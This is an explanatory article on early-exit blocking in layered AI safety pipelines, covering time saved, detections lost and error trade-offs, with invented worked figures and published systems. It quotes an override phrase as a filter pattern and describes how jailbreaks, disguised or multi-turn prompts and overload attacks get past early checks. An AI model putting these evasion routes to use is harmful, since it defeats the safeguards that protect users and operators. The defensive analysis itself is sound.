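# Early-exit blocking in multi-stage AI safety pipelines: time saved, detections lost, and which check gets the credit

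## How a safety pipeline stops a request early

Early-exit blocking runs a series of safety checks on each request to an AI service, usually from fastest to slowest. If a check rates the request as likely enough to be an attack, the service refuses it and skips the remaining checks. This saves time and computation, but nobody learns what the skipped checks would have found, including any evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

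The attacks at issue are mostly jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a language model to give help that its developer trained it to withhold. A prompt injection is text containing an attacker's instructions, which the model then follows instead of the operator's. The attacker may type it into the chat or plant it in a document that the model will read. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, argue that language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they take in instructions and data as one stream of text and have no mechanism at run time for telling them apart. Operators therefore put checks around the model. Each check is a stage with its own detector, threshold and list of permitted actions, and the stages together form a pipeline.

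### One request, four stages

Suppose a user asks a company's coding assistant for a program that copies saved passwords off other people's computers, and says it is research for a novel.

The pattern filter runs first. It compares the request with a list of regular expressions, which are patterns of characters. A phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions" would match. The password request matches none of the patterns, so it passes. The comparison is fast. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern stage that covers common injection phrases and fragments of shell commands and finishes in under a millisecond.

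The next check is a small classifier, a statistical model trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless prompts. It returns a score, typically between 0 and 1. The fastest one that Majhi and colleagues tested uses the frequencies of words and word pairs and takes 3.4 ms on an ordinary processor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a probe, a small model that takes as input the hidden states the main model already computes when it processes a prompt. In the password case, the words about stealing credentials raise the score and the mention of a novel lowers it, so it falls somewhere in the middle.

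A middling score sends the request to a judge, a second language model with written instructions for deciding whether a request is harmful. Judges vary widely in speed. *SHIELD* (2026), which describes a defence against prompts designed to exhaust a service's computing resources, reports 1,600 ms per query for the stage that calls a language model. The guard model in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) has a median latency of 19 to 25 ms. It writes a single token, allow or block, and about 93% of the text it reads is a preamble shared by all requests. In this example, the judge classifies the novel as a wrapper around a request for working code and blocks the request before the main model starts to answer.

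If the judge had missed the attack, an output check would still have examined the answer. Some output checks wait for the finished text, while others read it as the model writes and can stop it partway. The classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), built at the AI developer Anthropic, first assesses the prompt alone, then examines the response in batches of tokens, always together with the prompt. *PGuard* (2026) replayed the risk scores of one such detector and found that 86.3% of the unsafe responses the detector caught had crossed the threshold within the first 10% of the text. That percentage excludes unsafe responses the detector missed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, reports that the same detection model consistently adds more delay when it checks the finished answer than when it checks the prompt.

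Real pipelines vary in what their stages inspect. Ahmed and colleagues' framework has a layer between the input screen and the output audit that labels each piece of retrieved text with its source, so that a planted document cannot override the operator's policy. An AI agent, which acts through tools such as a file system or a payment service, may need a check at each tool call. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* warns that its input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and its output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. Any steps between those two points need their own checks.

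### Three verdicts

A stage can return one of three verdicts: block the request, allow it, or escalate it to a later stage for a decision. An early block stops all later stages from running on that request, and an early allow lets the request skip them.

In its simplest form, given by Kramár and colleagues, the rule sets two thresholds on the probe's score *s*. The pipeline clears the prompt if *s* is at or below τ₁ and flags it as an attack if *s* is at or above τ₂. Scores between the thresholds fall in the review band, where a language model decides. In one configuration, it decided 8% of prompts. GuardChain, the pipeline of Majhi and colleagues, uses the same three verdicts.

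Many stages have fewer or different options. The first classifier in Cunningham and colleagues' pipeline can allow or escalate a request but cannot refuse it, so the pipeline has early allows at its first stage but no early blocks. *ChannelGuard* (2026) describes a gate that compares each sentence of a text with a list of known attack phrases. The gate blocks close matches without calling a model. For moderate matches, it cuts the text to its first few sentences and lets the process continue instead of escalating. Escalation can also lead to a person. OpenAI recommends pausing for human approval when an agent proposes an ambiguous or high-risk action, and refusing if the reviewer does not answer in time. Engineers call this default refusal of unresolved cases fail-closed.

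A pipeline also needs a rule for when its stages disagree. Under an any-block rule, a block from any stage is final. A release rule lets a later stage clear a request that an earlier stage flagged, provided the later stage judges it benign and specified conditions are met.

The two shortcuts fail in opposite directions: a wrong early block turns away a legitimate user whom a later stage might have let in, while a wrong early allow lets through an attack that a later stage might have caught. The idea of staged detection comes from computer vision. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) ran a 38-stage face detector over small windows of an image and dropped a window as soon as any stage found no face in it. They saw a similar idea in an earlier two-network detector by Rowley and colleagues. Their shortcut corresponds to an early allow,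 because the windows that left early were the ones without a face, and a suspected face had to go through every stage.

In machine learning, "early exit" can also mean stopping the computation inside a single neural network. A network computes its answer layer by layer, and some networks have extra outputs at intermediate layers. If one of these outputs is confident enough, the deeper layers never run. Early-exit blocking skips whole checks, which are often separate models on separate machines. The two ideas are related, and Majhi and colleagues list BranchyNet, a network with such intermediate exits, among the forerunners of their own pipeline. The probe that Kramár and colleagues built reuses numbers from a middle layer of the main model, but the model still completes its pass through the prompt, so the probe is not an early exit within the network.

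### Four layouts

A pipeline's layout determines which requests reach which stage. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) sorts 19 published defences against prompt injection by layout. It calls seven of them routed and three gated. In six more, every stage runs on the inputs meant for it, and the publications for the last three do not state the routing.

**Every stage runs** on each request, and a rule combines the verdicts at the end. No request can be blocked early, and the operator gets a complete record of each stage's verdicts. The count of six includes four defences in which each stage checks only part of the material, divided for instance by message role or by the phase of a tool call, so a given piece of text may not go through all the stages.

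A **gated** pipeline is the simplest form of early-exit blocking. Each stage receives only the requests that earlier stages did not block. No stage can allow a request early, so a harmless request still has to pass every check.

In a **routed** pipeline, a later stage receives only what an earlier stage escalated as uncertain or suspicious. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, about 10% of traffic goes on to the second classifier. They point out that a flag from the first stage only triggers a second check, so the first stage can use little compute and flag requests fairly readily. In other routed pipelines, the first stage also blocks some requests itself. One example is BARBICAN, which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş built to guard the tool calls of AI agents. On a test set of 25,000 prompts, its store of known attack patterns blocked 2,132 outright, while 7,453 fell into the review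 band and went to a small neural classifier.

In a **parallel** layout, the stages start at the same moment. This affects when the checks run but doesn't determine how the pipeline combines their verdicts. The service can refuse as soon as one stage returns a block, but by then it has already started the others. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails*, part of the manual for its guardrail software, recommends this layout for independent checks that spend most of their time waiting for an outside service, and advises against it for checks that keep the local processor busy, which may gain nothing. Checks that rewrite the request also cause problems, because the result can depend on which check finishes first.

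OpenAI uses "parallel" differently, for a check that runs alongside the main agent. The alternative in its guide is a blocking check, which must finish before the agent starts. The guide recommends blocking when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and running in parallel when speed matters more than the work wasted on requests that turn out to be attacks.

### An invented example

None of these published evaluations includes the verdict that every stage would have returned on every request in a single stream of traffic. The following example does, with all figures invented for easy arithmetic.

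A service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks and 99,000 are benign. It runs three stages in the order A, B, C. The example leaves out the output check.

| Stage | Kind of check | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pattern filter | 5 ms |
| B | Small classifier | 50 ms |
| C | Language-model judge | 800 ms |

*Invented example: the stages.*

The next table sorts the 1,000 attacks by the stages that would detect them if all three stages ran on every request.

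| Stages that would detect the attack | Attacks per day |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 350 |
| A and B | 50 |
| A and C | 60 |
| A only | 40 |
| B and C | 200 |
| B only | 50 |
| C only | 100 |
| None | 150 |
| **Total** | **1,000** |

*Invented example: the attacks.*

An operator whose pipeline stops at the first block could not fill in this table from its own logs, because when A blocks an attack, the logs don't record whether B or C would have blocked it too.

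For the benign requests the example assumes the gated layout and the any-block rule, and it records which stage blocks each request first.

| First stage to block | Benign requests per day |
|---|---|
| A | 99 |
| B | 198 |
| C | 297 |
| None (the request goes through) | 98,406 |
| **Total** | **99,000** |

*Invented example: the benign requests.*

Of the 99 benign requests that A blocks, C would clear 80 and block the other 19 if it examined them.

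### Four measures of error

The base rate is the share of attacks in the traffic that a stage sees. For stage A in the invented example, it is 1,000 / 100,000, or 1%. Test sets tend to have a far higher base rate. Majhi and colleagues used a main test set with 55% attacks and another with 97%. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran BARBICAN on 25,000 prompts, half of which were attacks.

The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that the pipeline blocks. The three stages of the invented example together block 99 + 198 + 297 = 594 of 99,000 benign requests, or 0.6%. Ahmed and colleagues measured 4.8% for their framework, which would mean 4,752 mistaken refusals a day at the invented service. Operators of live systems often report the share of all traffic that the pipeline flags instead, which they can count without knowing which requests were attacks. Cunningham and colleagues give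 0.05% for their final system, or 50 requests in 100,000. The invented pipeline blocks 1,444 in 100,000, but their system looks for a much narrower class of harm, chiefly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Recall is the share of attacks that the pipeline blocks. In the invented example, 850 of the 1,000 attacks are detected by at least one stage, so recall is 85%.

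Precision is the share of blocked requests that are attacks. Here the pipeline blocks 850 attacks and 594 benign requests, so its precision is 850 / 1,444, or about 59%. Roughly two in five refusals therefore go to legitimate users, even though the false-positive rate is well under 1%, because benign requests outnumber attacks by 99 to 1. Precision on a test set can also mislead, because it depends on the proportion of attacks in the set. Attacks make up 97% of the test set of Majhi and colleagues, so a detector that blocked everything would reach 97% precision and 100% recall while refusing all 100 benign prompts.

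## How much time and computation an early block saves

An early block saves the running time of every check it skips. For stages that run one after another, the expected checking time per request is

E[T] = r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + … + rₙtₙ

where tᵢ is the time stage i takes and rᵢ is the share of all requests that reach it. Every request reaches the first stage, so r₁ = 1. Each later share equals the one before it minus the requests that left the pipeline in between. Majhi and colleagues give the same sum for GuardChain.

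In the invented example, stage A blocks 599 of the 100,000 daily requests (500 attacks and 99 benign requests), so 99,401 reach B. B blocks another 448 (250 attacks and 198 benign requests), so 98,953 reach C. The expected time is

5 + (0.99401 × 50) + (0.98953 × 800) = 846.3 ms

Running all three stages takes 855 ms per request. The early blocks save an average of 8.7 ms per request, or about 1%. Over a day, they save 14.5 minutes out of nearly 24 hours of checking. Blocks at C save no checking time because C is the last stage.

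A block at A skips 850 ms of later checks and a block at B skips 800 ms, whether the request is harmful or benign. Mistakenly blocked benign requests account for 2.4 ms of the 8.7 ms saved, or more than a quarter.

### Errors in published estimates

The average time per request is the sum of each stage's time multiplied by the share of requests that reach that stage. An easy mistake is to use the share that leave there instead, which omits the time those requests spent at earlier stages.

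*Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) makes this mistake for a four-level cascade that decides whether a model should answer a prompt. It assumes that the levels take 1, 5, 20 and 50 ms, and that 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of queries leave at each level respectively. It weights each time by the share of queries that leave at that level, which gives a mean of 4.3 ms. But a query at the third level has already been through the first two, so the weights should be the shares that reach each level, which are 100%, 30%, 10% and 2%. The mean is then 5.5 ms. The measured mean was 42.78 ms, so the assumed times or shares must also be far off.

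Majhi and colleagues seem to make the same mistake in their cost estimate. On their test set of unfamiliar attacks, the small classifier settled 79.7% of prompts and sent the other 20.3% to a model on a graphics processor (GPU). The classifier costs $2.77 per million requests and the GPU model $6.80. Their combined figure of $3.58 matches 0.797 × 2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80. But the escalated prompts also went through the classifier, so the cost should be 2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80, or $4.15. This lowers the saving compared with running the GPU model on every prompt from 47% to 39%.

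The formula also requires each stage's time on the requests that reach it. In another GuardChain test, the pattern filter removed 18% of prompts before they reached the classifier, but the mean time fell by 34%, from 49.4 to 32.4 ms. The removed prompts may have been slower to check than the rest, or conditions may have differed between the two timing runs.

### Why the base rate matters so much

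The invented detectors save 625 ms on the average attack: A blocks half of the attacks, skipping 850 ms each time, and B blocks another quarter, skipping 800 ms. On the average benign request they save only 2.45 ms, because they block so few. If p is the base rate, the average saving in milliseconds is

625p + 2.45(1 − p)

| Attacks as share of traffic | Average saving | Share of the full 855 ms |
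|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7 ms | 1% |
| 10% | 64.7 ms | 8% |
| 50% | 313.7 ms | 37% |
| 97% | 606.3 ms | 71% |

*Invented example: time saved by early blocks at four base rates, with the same detectors throughout.*

A test set that is half attacks makes the saving look 36 times as large as it is in the service's real traffic. Better detectors would not remove this difference. At a base rate of 1%, even a perfect stage A, which blocked every attack and no benign request, would save 8.5 ms per request on average, because 99% of requests would still need all three checks.

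Published speed-ups may also overstate the time saved, because they depend on the baseline and the mix of requests. Sharma and colleagues timed their cascade on 1,000 requests with a balanced mix of safe, unsafe and adversarial prompts, which they describe as simulating real traffic. They report that it was 10.5 times as fast as a simulated outside product that takes 450 ms, but it was only 2.8 times as fast as running their own detectors on every query. Ordinary traffic would also contain far fewer obvious violations for the first filter to stop.

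At a low base rate, a stage that can only block may add more time than it saves. Stage A adds 5 ms to every request, and its blocks save 5.1 ms on average. Without A, however, the expected time would be 842 or 843 ms, about 3 to 4 ms less than with it, because Stage B would catch 400 of the 500 attacks that A blocks. The reason to keep A is that it detects 40 attacks that no other stage does.

### Clearing harmless requests saves far more

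Suppose instead that A blocks nothing and clears 90% of traffic early. The other 10% goes on to B and C, so the expected time is 5 + 0.10 × 850 = 90 ms. This saves 765 ms, about 88 times as much as the early blocks did. Nearly all traffic is benign, so a pipeline becomes much faster only if most benign requests can skip the slow checks.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction with a second model of similar capability could double the cost of the service. Their combination of a probe and a language model made fewer weighted errors on the test data than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of its inference cost, though the error bars are wide. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so if all prompts cost the same to check, about 2% of them went to the language model.

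Early filtering saves even more time in security monitoring, where attacks are much rarer than in most prompt datasets. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a cascade that receives 422,509 computer events a day. Detectors that take 11 millionths of a second per event reduce these to 4,732 signals. After the system combines related signals, 85 alerts go to a language model. The slower of the two models tested takes 6.1 seconds per alert, so it gets through all 85 in less than nine minutes. It would need almost 30 days to read all of one day's events.

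Settling prompts early can save money without saving time. GuardChain's small classifier settles 80% of familiar prompts, so few reach the GPU model. But the classifier takes 49.4 ms, about twice as long as the GPU model. The whole pipeline averaged 32.8 ms, compared with 24.3 ms for the GPU model alone. By the formula, the pipeline would cost about $2.40 per million requests, roughly a third of the $6.80 for the GPU model alone.

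### Constitutional Classifiers++

The best-documented savings in live traffic come from Constitutional Classifiers++, published in January 2026. Its first stage escalates suspicious exchanges (each a prompt and the response so far) but never blocks them, so the savings come from allowing the rest early.

Cunningham and colleagues began with a single classifier that examined every exchange and needed 50% more computation than Anthropic's previous system. They then trained a new pair of classifiers. The first costs about a third as much as the second and screens all traffic, and about 10% continues to the second. Setting the cost of the second classifier at 1 per exchange, the arithmetic is:

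- First stage: 1.00 × 0.333 = 0.333
- Second stage: 0.10 × 1 = 0.100
- Total: 0.433

The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of the total computation, the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Running the second classifier on everything would take 1 unit of computation, so by this arithmetic the two-stage design reduces computation by a factor of 2.3.

The reported reduction is larger, at 5.4-fold, because it includes other improvements. The updated second-stage classifier and more efficient software for running the models together account for a 3-fold reduction, which leaves a factor of 1.8 (5.4 / 3) for the two-stage design. This is somewhat below 2.3, but the inputs are approximate.

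The first stage accounted for 77% of the computation, so further savings had to come mainly from there. The next version replaced the first classifier with a linear probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that such probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. On Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

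During a month of live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. If the probe's own computation is negligible, the total is 0.055 on the same scale. The earlier two-stage system's 0.433 is 7.9 times as large, which agrees with the reported 8-fold reduction. Compared with the single classifier, the reduction is about 40-fold.

| System | Computation (previous system = 100) | Traffic reaching the second stage |
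|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | no second stage |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | no second stage |
| Two classifiers | 27.8 | about 10% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | about 5.5% |

*Relative cost of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared.*

The 40-fold reduction is relative to the system that uses the most computation. The reduction relative to the previous system is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the main model, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

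Human testing did not show whether the two-stage design weakened the defence. Testers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts against the pair of classifiers, two in 226,000 against the single classifier and one in 198,000 against the final system. The first two rates are almost identical, but with so few discoveries, the testing could easily have missed a real difference. Testers took an average of 33 hours to find a serious weakness in the pair of classifiers, less than for the single classifier.

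Letting the probe block exchanges itself would have saved very little more. The final system refused 0.05% of traffic and escalated 5.5%, or one refusal for every 110 escalations. Even if the probe alone had blocked every exchange that the full system refused, this would have reduced the second classifier's work by less than 1%, and the second classifier would no longer have checked those refusals.

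### What the average hides

Early blocks speed up only refusals. In the invented example, all 98,406 benign requests that get through still spend the full 855 ms in the checks, so users who receive an answer get none of the 8.7 ms average saving.

Early allows help many of these users but don't speed up the slowest cases. If A clears 90% of traffic, most users wait 5 ms and the rest wait up to 855 ms. The mean of 90 ms doesn't describe either group, so operators also track percentiles. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finish, is still 855 ms here.

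The split was wider in CASCADE, a defence for AI agents' tool connections. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) audited it request by request and reported a median time of 34 ms, a mean of 834 ms and a 95th percentile of 3,266 ms. Nearly all of the mean came from a review model that handled 32.6% of requests at 2.5 seconds each, while the others took 24 ms on average. About 70% of the test prompts were malicious, so ordinary traffic might send a different share to the review model.

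### Running checks at the same time

If the three invented stages start together and don't compete for the same hardware, a request that passes all of them waits only for the slowest, which takes 800 ms. When they run one after another, it waits 855 ms. Legitimate users therefore save 55 ms, more than six times the average saving from early blocks. The service can still refuse a request early, at 5 ms if A blocks it or 50 ms if B does.

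The disadvantage is that B and C have already started by the time A returns a block. If the service cannot cancel them, it saves no computation. If it can cancel them immediately, early refusals save 8.4 ms of processing per request, compared with 8.7 ms when the stages run in order.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, runs checks alongside the main model by default, so the model may already have used tokens or run tools when a check fails.

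An early block saves more when the checks run alongside the main model. If all checks finish before the model starts, a block at A and a block at C prevent the same amount of writing. If the checks run in order while the model writes, a block at A stops it after 5 ms, whereas a service that waited for all three results would let it write for 855 ms. In the invented example, early blocks would then save another 14.5 minutes of the main model's running time a day, assuming its answers take at least 855 ms to write. That may be worth more than the checking time saved if the main model costs more to run than the checks. An early block can also stop an agent before it uses a tool, and some tool actions, such as sending an email, are hard to undo.

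### Load and attack waves

A 1% saving can matter on a machine that is almost full. At 855 ms each, 100,000 requests a day keep a single copy of the invented pipeline busy 99% of the time. Early blocks lower this to 98%. For requests that arrive at random at a steady average rate, queueing theory gives the mean wait before checking starts as

λE[T²] / 2(1 − ρ)

where λ is the number of arrivals per second, E[T²] is the average of the squared checking time and ρ is the share of time the machine is busy. The wait falls from about 41 seconds to about 20. A sensible operator would add a second copy long before this point, and with the traffic split between two copies, early blocks would shorten the wait by only about 8 ms.

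Early blocks save much more time when attacks surge. Suppose the service receives 99,000 attacks in a day on top of its 99,000 benign requests, with the usual mix of attack types. Without early blocks, the total checking time doubles to 47 hours. With them, it rises 27%, from 23.5 to 29.8 hours. Early blocks also reduce the number of requests the judge examines from 198,000 to about 123,000.

This protection depends on which prompts the attacker sends. Someone trying to overload the service would look for requests that A and B let through. If all the extra attacks got past A and B, the judge would receive nearly all 198,000 requests. Even light traffic can overload a slow final stage. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that switching on CASCADE's review model cut throughput from 83.6 requests per second to 1.2 on a single laptop that handled one request at a time.

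## Detections lost when later checks do not run

The effect of stopping at an early block depends on how the pipeline combines its stages' verdicts. If a block from any stage is final, the skipped checks could not have changed the decision, and the operator loses only the information about what they would have found. If a later stage can overrule an earlier one, stopping also removes the chance to correct a mistaken refusal. Stopping early to allow a request is more dangerous, because it can let through an attack that a later check would have caught.

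### When any block is final

Under the any-block rule, a request that A blocks stays blocked whatever B and C return. The invented pipeline therefore blocks the same 850 attacks and 594 benign requests a day whether it stops at the first block or runs all three stages on every request.

Early exit reduces the number of detections recorded. If every stage ran on every request, stage A would detect 500 attacks, B 650 and C 710, for a total of 1,860 detections. A pipeline that stops at the first detection records only one for each of the 850 attacks it blocks, so the other 1,010 never occur.

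Some of the skipped checks would have added information that the blocking check lacks. If a user asks for a program that steals passwords, a pattern filter can log which phrase it matched. A language-model judge could also record what the user wanted to do and how much damage the program might cause. Security staff use the type and severity of an attack to decide what to investigate first.

Operators also need evidence before they suspend an account. In the invented example, A blocks 599 requests a day. If C also ran on those requests, it would block 429 of them (410 attacks and 19 benign requests) and allow 170 (90 attacks and 80 benign requests). An operator that suspends users on A's verdict alone cannot tell which requests C would have allowed, although nearly half of those 170 came from legitimate users.

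Blocked requests are also useful for training the next version of a classifier. If only A has checked them, their labels repeat A's mistakes, and a new version of B would be trained on 99 benign requests a day labelled as attacks.

### Pipelines with a memory

Stopping early leaves the outcome unchanged only if the pipeline evaluates each request on its own. Suppose C also rates severity, and the service suspends an account after three severe requests. An attacker sends ten prompts that all contain a phrase on A's list. A blocks all ten, so C never rates them. The eleventh prompt gets past all three stages. If C had examined the earlier prompts and rated them severe, the service would have suspended the account after the third.

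GuardChain has no such memory. Majhi and colleagues note that it processes each prompt separately, although some jailbreaks spread a harmful request over several turns that look harmless individually. They tested two of their small classifiers on 500 artificial conversations of five turns, each ending in a known attack prompt. One classifier flagged every conversation, typically at the second turn. In 71% of the conversations, the other flagged nothing before the last turn. The conversations all followed fixed templates, which probably made them easier to recognise than conversations written by a real attacker.

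As a remedy, Majhi and colleagues suggest that the GPU model could carry information from one turn to the next, but it could do this only for turns that reach it. GuardChain sends 1.9% of familiar prompts to the GPU model, so if conversation turns were filtered at the same rate as these test prompts, almost none would reach it.

### Precedents in web and mail filters

Filters for websites and email offer the same shortcut, and their documentation describes what it skips.

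The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of rules for firewalls that inspect traffic to a website. As CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains, a matching rule adds points to a request's score instead of blocking the request outright. A critical finding adds 5 points, and less severe ones add 2 to 4. The firewall blocks the request if its score reaches a threshold, 5 by default.

The rules for requests run in two phases. The first examines the headers, which include details such as the browser type, and the second examines the body, which holds any content the user submits. Normally the firewall compares the total with the threshold only after both phases. With early blocking, it also compares them after the first phase. If the total is already high enough, the firewall blocks the request without inspecting the body, so most of the rules never run. The option works the same way for the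 server's responses.

Matching rules only add points, so a request that reaches the threshold in the first phase would still be blocked after the second. As under the any-block rule, stopping early doesn't change the decision, but it hides any alerts the later rules would have raised, so the logs may show only part of an attack. CRS calls these hidden alerts a "major drawback" and leaves early blocking off by default. One false positive can also hide another. After the operator corrects a header rule that wrongly blocked a user, the same request reaches the body rules for the first time, and one of those may block it too.

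CRS's *New feature spotlight* (2024), written by one of the developers, presents the shorter log as the main benefit. In its example, 5% of traffic is attacks and the header rules catch half of them, so early blocking skips the body rules for only 2.5% of requests. That saves little computing time, but operators have far fewer alerts to read about attacks already stopped. The two accounts are compatible because extra alerts burden operators who only want attacks stopped but provide evidence for those who investigate attackers or retrain detectors.

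Waiting for later checks can also change the outcome if something else acts on the request first. CRS's *The Case for Early Blocking* (2022) describes a scanner that contacted a web server by its numeric address. A header rule flagged the request, but before the second phase the server redirected the scanner to the site's domain name. The scanner could then use that name in its next request, and the same rule would not flag it.

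Early blocking, combined with a lower threshold of 3 points, refused the first request before the redirect. Afterwards the median number of these requests fell from two to one per scanner per day, though the sample was only a few dozen scanners. An AI service runs a similar risk if an agent starts using tools before all its checks have finished. Attackers can also learn useful information from visible differences between the refusals of different stages.

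SpamAssassin, an email filter, adds up points too, but some of its rules subtract them. An operator can mark a rule for "short-circuiting", so that a match makes the filter skip the remaining rules. The match can block the message early by classifying it as spam, with a default score of 100, or allow it early by classifying it as legitimate, with a score of −100. If the rule runs early enough, a match also prevents network lookups.

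Stopping early can change SpamAssassin's decision because rules that subtract points act as a kind of release rule. In an example from its documentation, a rule scores a message at 5.5, barely over the spam threshold, and skips the remaining rules. A later rule that subtracted a point could have brought the score back under the threshold. The documentation recommends short-circuiting on rules that separate spam from legitimate mail almost perfectly.

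When a rule immediately classifies a message as spam or legitimate, the filter excludes that rule from its automatic training. It can also write the name of the rule that stopped the checks into the message's header, so that a reader can tell a rule that found nothing from one that never ran. An AI pipeline's logs need to record the same distinction, or an analyst may read a missing verdict as a benign one.

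### When a later stage can overrule a block

Suppose the invented service lets C overrule A. Of the requests that A blocks, C would clear 80 of the 99 benign ones and 90 of the 500 attacks. Mistaken refusals would fall from 594 a day to 514, and blocked attacks from 850 to 760. If the pipeline halts at A instead, it blocks those 90 attacks but also refuses those 80 benign requests. Which is better depends on how serious the operator considers each kind of error, the same comparison that sets the threshold for halting.

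If both B and C had to judge a request benign before the service released it, the service would release only the 40 attacks that A alone detects, but still up to 80 of the benign requests. A rule that relied on C alone would release 50 more attacks.

If C could also overrule B, the service would release another 50 attacks and block 710 in total, the same number C would block alone. A and B would add nothing to recall, however good they were, because an attacker would only have to get past C.

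Results for GuardChain suggest that an early stage can worsen detection if no later stage can overrule it. GuardChain's small classifier alone reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.968 on familiar prompts. Putting the pattern filter first lowered F1 to 0.909 because the classifier never examined the prompts that the filter had already decided.

Majhi and colleagues do not break down the filter's errors. If the filter only blocked prompts and never cleared any, a fall of that size means it wrongly refused at least 400 benign prompts, out of 2,756, that the classifier would have passed. Under an any-block rule, running the classifier on those prompts afterwards would not release them. The classifier would have to be able to overrule the filter, as CASCADE's review model can for some flags.

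### When an early allow lets an attack through

Now suppose that A also clears 90,000 requests a day early, and that 100 of these are attacks. B or C would catch 350 (70%) of the 500 attacks that A misses. If the 100 are typical of those 500, the pipeline misses 70 attacks that it would otherwise have blocked, and recall falls from 85% to 78%.

These misses are hard to notice because only one in 900 cleared requests is an attack, and a successful attacker has no reason to complain, whereas a wrongly refused user might. Besides saving time, early allows let through some benign requests that B or C would have blocked by mistake.

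GuardChain provides a measured example. Majhi and colleagues drew on nine public collections of jailbreak prompts and tested the pipeline in three ways:

- **Familiar prompts.** Training and test prompts came from all nine collections.
- **Unfamiliar attacks.** The small classifier trained on four collections and faced prompts from the other five.
- **Disguised prompts.** The researchers altered the familiar prompts with number-for-letter substitutions, misspellings and invisible characters.

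The classifier escalates prompts to the GPU model if they score between 0.35 and 0.65. This works only if unfamiliar attacks score in that range, and many did not. The classifier relies on how often words and phrases from its training data appear in a prompt, so an attack in new vocabulary can get a very low score.

Without the GPU stage, the pipeline missed 2,307 of the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks (72%). Adding the GPU stage recovered 397 of them, and raised recall from 28% to 40% and F1 from 0.435 to 0.573. At most 1,910 of the missed attacks (60% of all unfamiliar attacks) can therefore have left the pipeline early, so Majhi and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe all 2,307 as confident mistakes that never reach the GPU model.

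The GPU model alone caught 97.5% of the same attacks, or about 3,116, while the full pipeline caught 1,286. The pipeline therefore let through at least 1,830 attacks that the GPU model would have detected. In almost all of the pipeline's misses, an early stage allowed an attack and a later stage would have reversed that decision.

Sending every prompt to the GPU model would have blocked more legitimate ones. The model wrongly blocked 42 of the 100 benign prompts, compared with 7 for the full pipeline, so the early allows also prevented some mistaken refusals. The GPU model still had an F1 of 0.981, but the test set contains so many attacks that blocking every prompt would score 0.985. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, but a false-positive rate of 42% would mean more than 41,000 mistaken refusals a day at the invented service.

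A wider review band recovered some of the attacks. When Majhi and colleagues escalated prompts scoring between 0.35 and 0.65, instead of between 0.45 and 0.55, F1 on the unfamiliar attacks rose from 0.478 to 0.573 and average time rose by 3.5 ms. On familiar prompts, the same change moved F1 by only 0.001, so an operator who tested only on those prompts would conclude that the narrow band was just as safe.

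The pipeline handled disguised prompts well in the main tests, where F1 was 0.942. In a further experiment, F1 was much lower, apparently because the classifier had been trained only on undisguised text. With the narrow band, the pipeline escalated 3.6% of prompts and reached an F1 of 0.35. Widening the band to 0.15–0.85 raised escalation to 34% and F1 to 0.65.

Majhi and colleagues also trained a small model to choose which prompts to escalate. On familiar prompts, it did slightly better than a fixed band. It escalated only 0.4% of disguised prompts, and F1 on those prompts fell to 0.31, compared with 0.39 for the fixed band. The model had learned when to escalate from prompts that the classifier handled well.

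### Attacks that several stages miss

An early allow often loses fewer detections than the skipped stage's overall recall suggests, because attacks that get past one detector tend to be harder for the others to detect as well. In the invented example, C detects 71% of all attacks but only 60% of those that A misses (300 of 500).

For two detectors that examine the same requests, the share of attacks that both miss is

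P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares that each detector misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and the second term disappears. If both detectors miss exactly the same attacks, ρ is 1.

B misses 35% of the attacks in the invented example and C misses 29%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.35 × 0.29, or about 10%. In fact, they both miss 190 of the 1,000 attacks (the 40 that only A detects and the 150 that no stage does). That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41:

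0.1015 + (0.41 × 0.2164) = 0.19

Multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes the misses are independent, gives an estimate of 102 attacks getting past both stages, a little over half the actual 190. C is still worth running after B because it catches 160 of the 350 attacks that B misses, though it would catch about 249 if the misses were independent.

### Seven safeguards tested together

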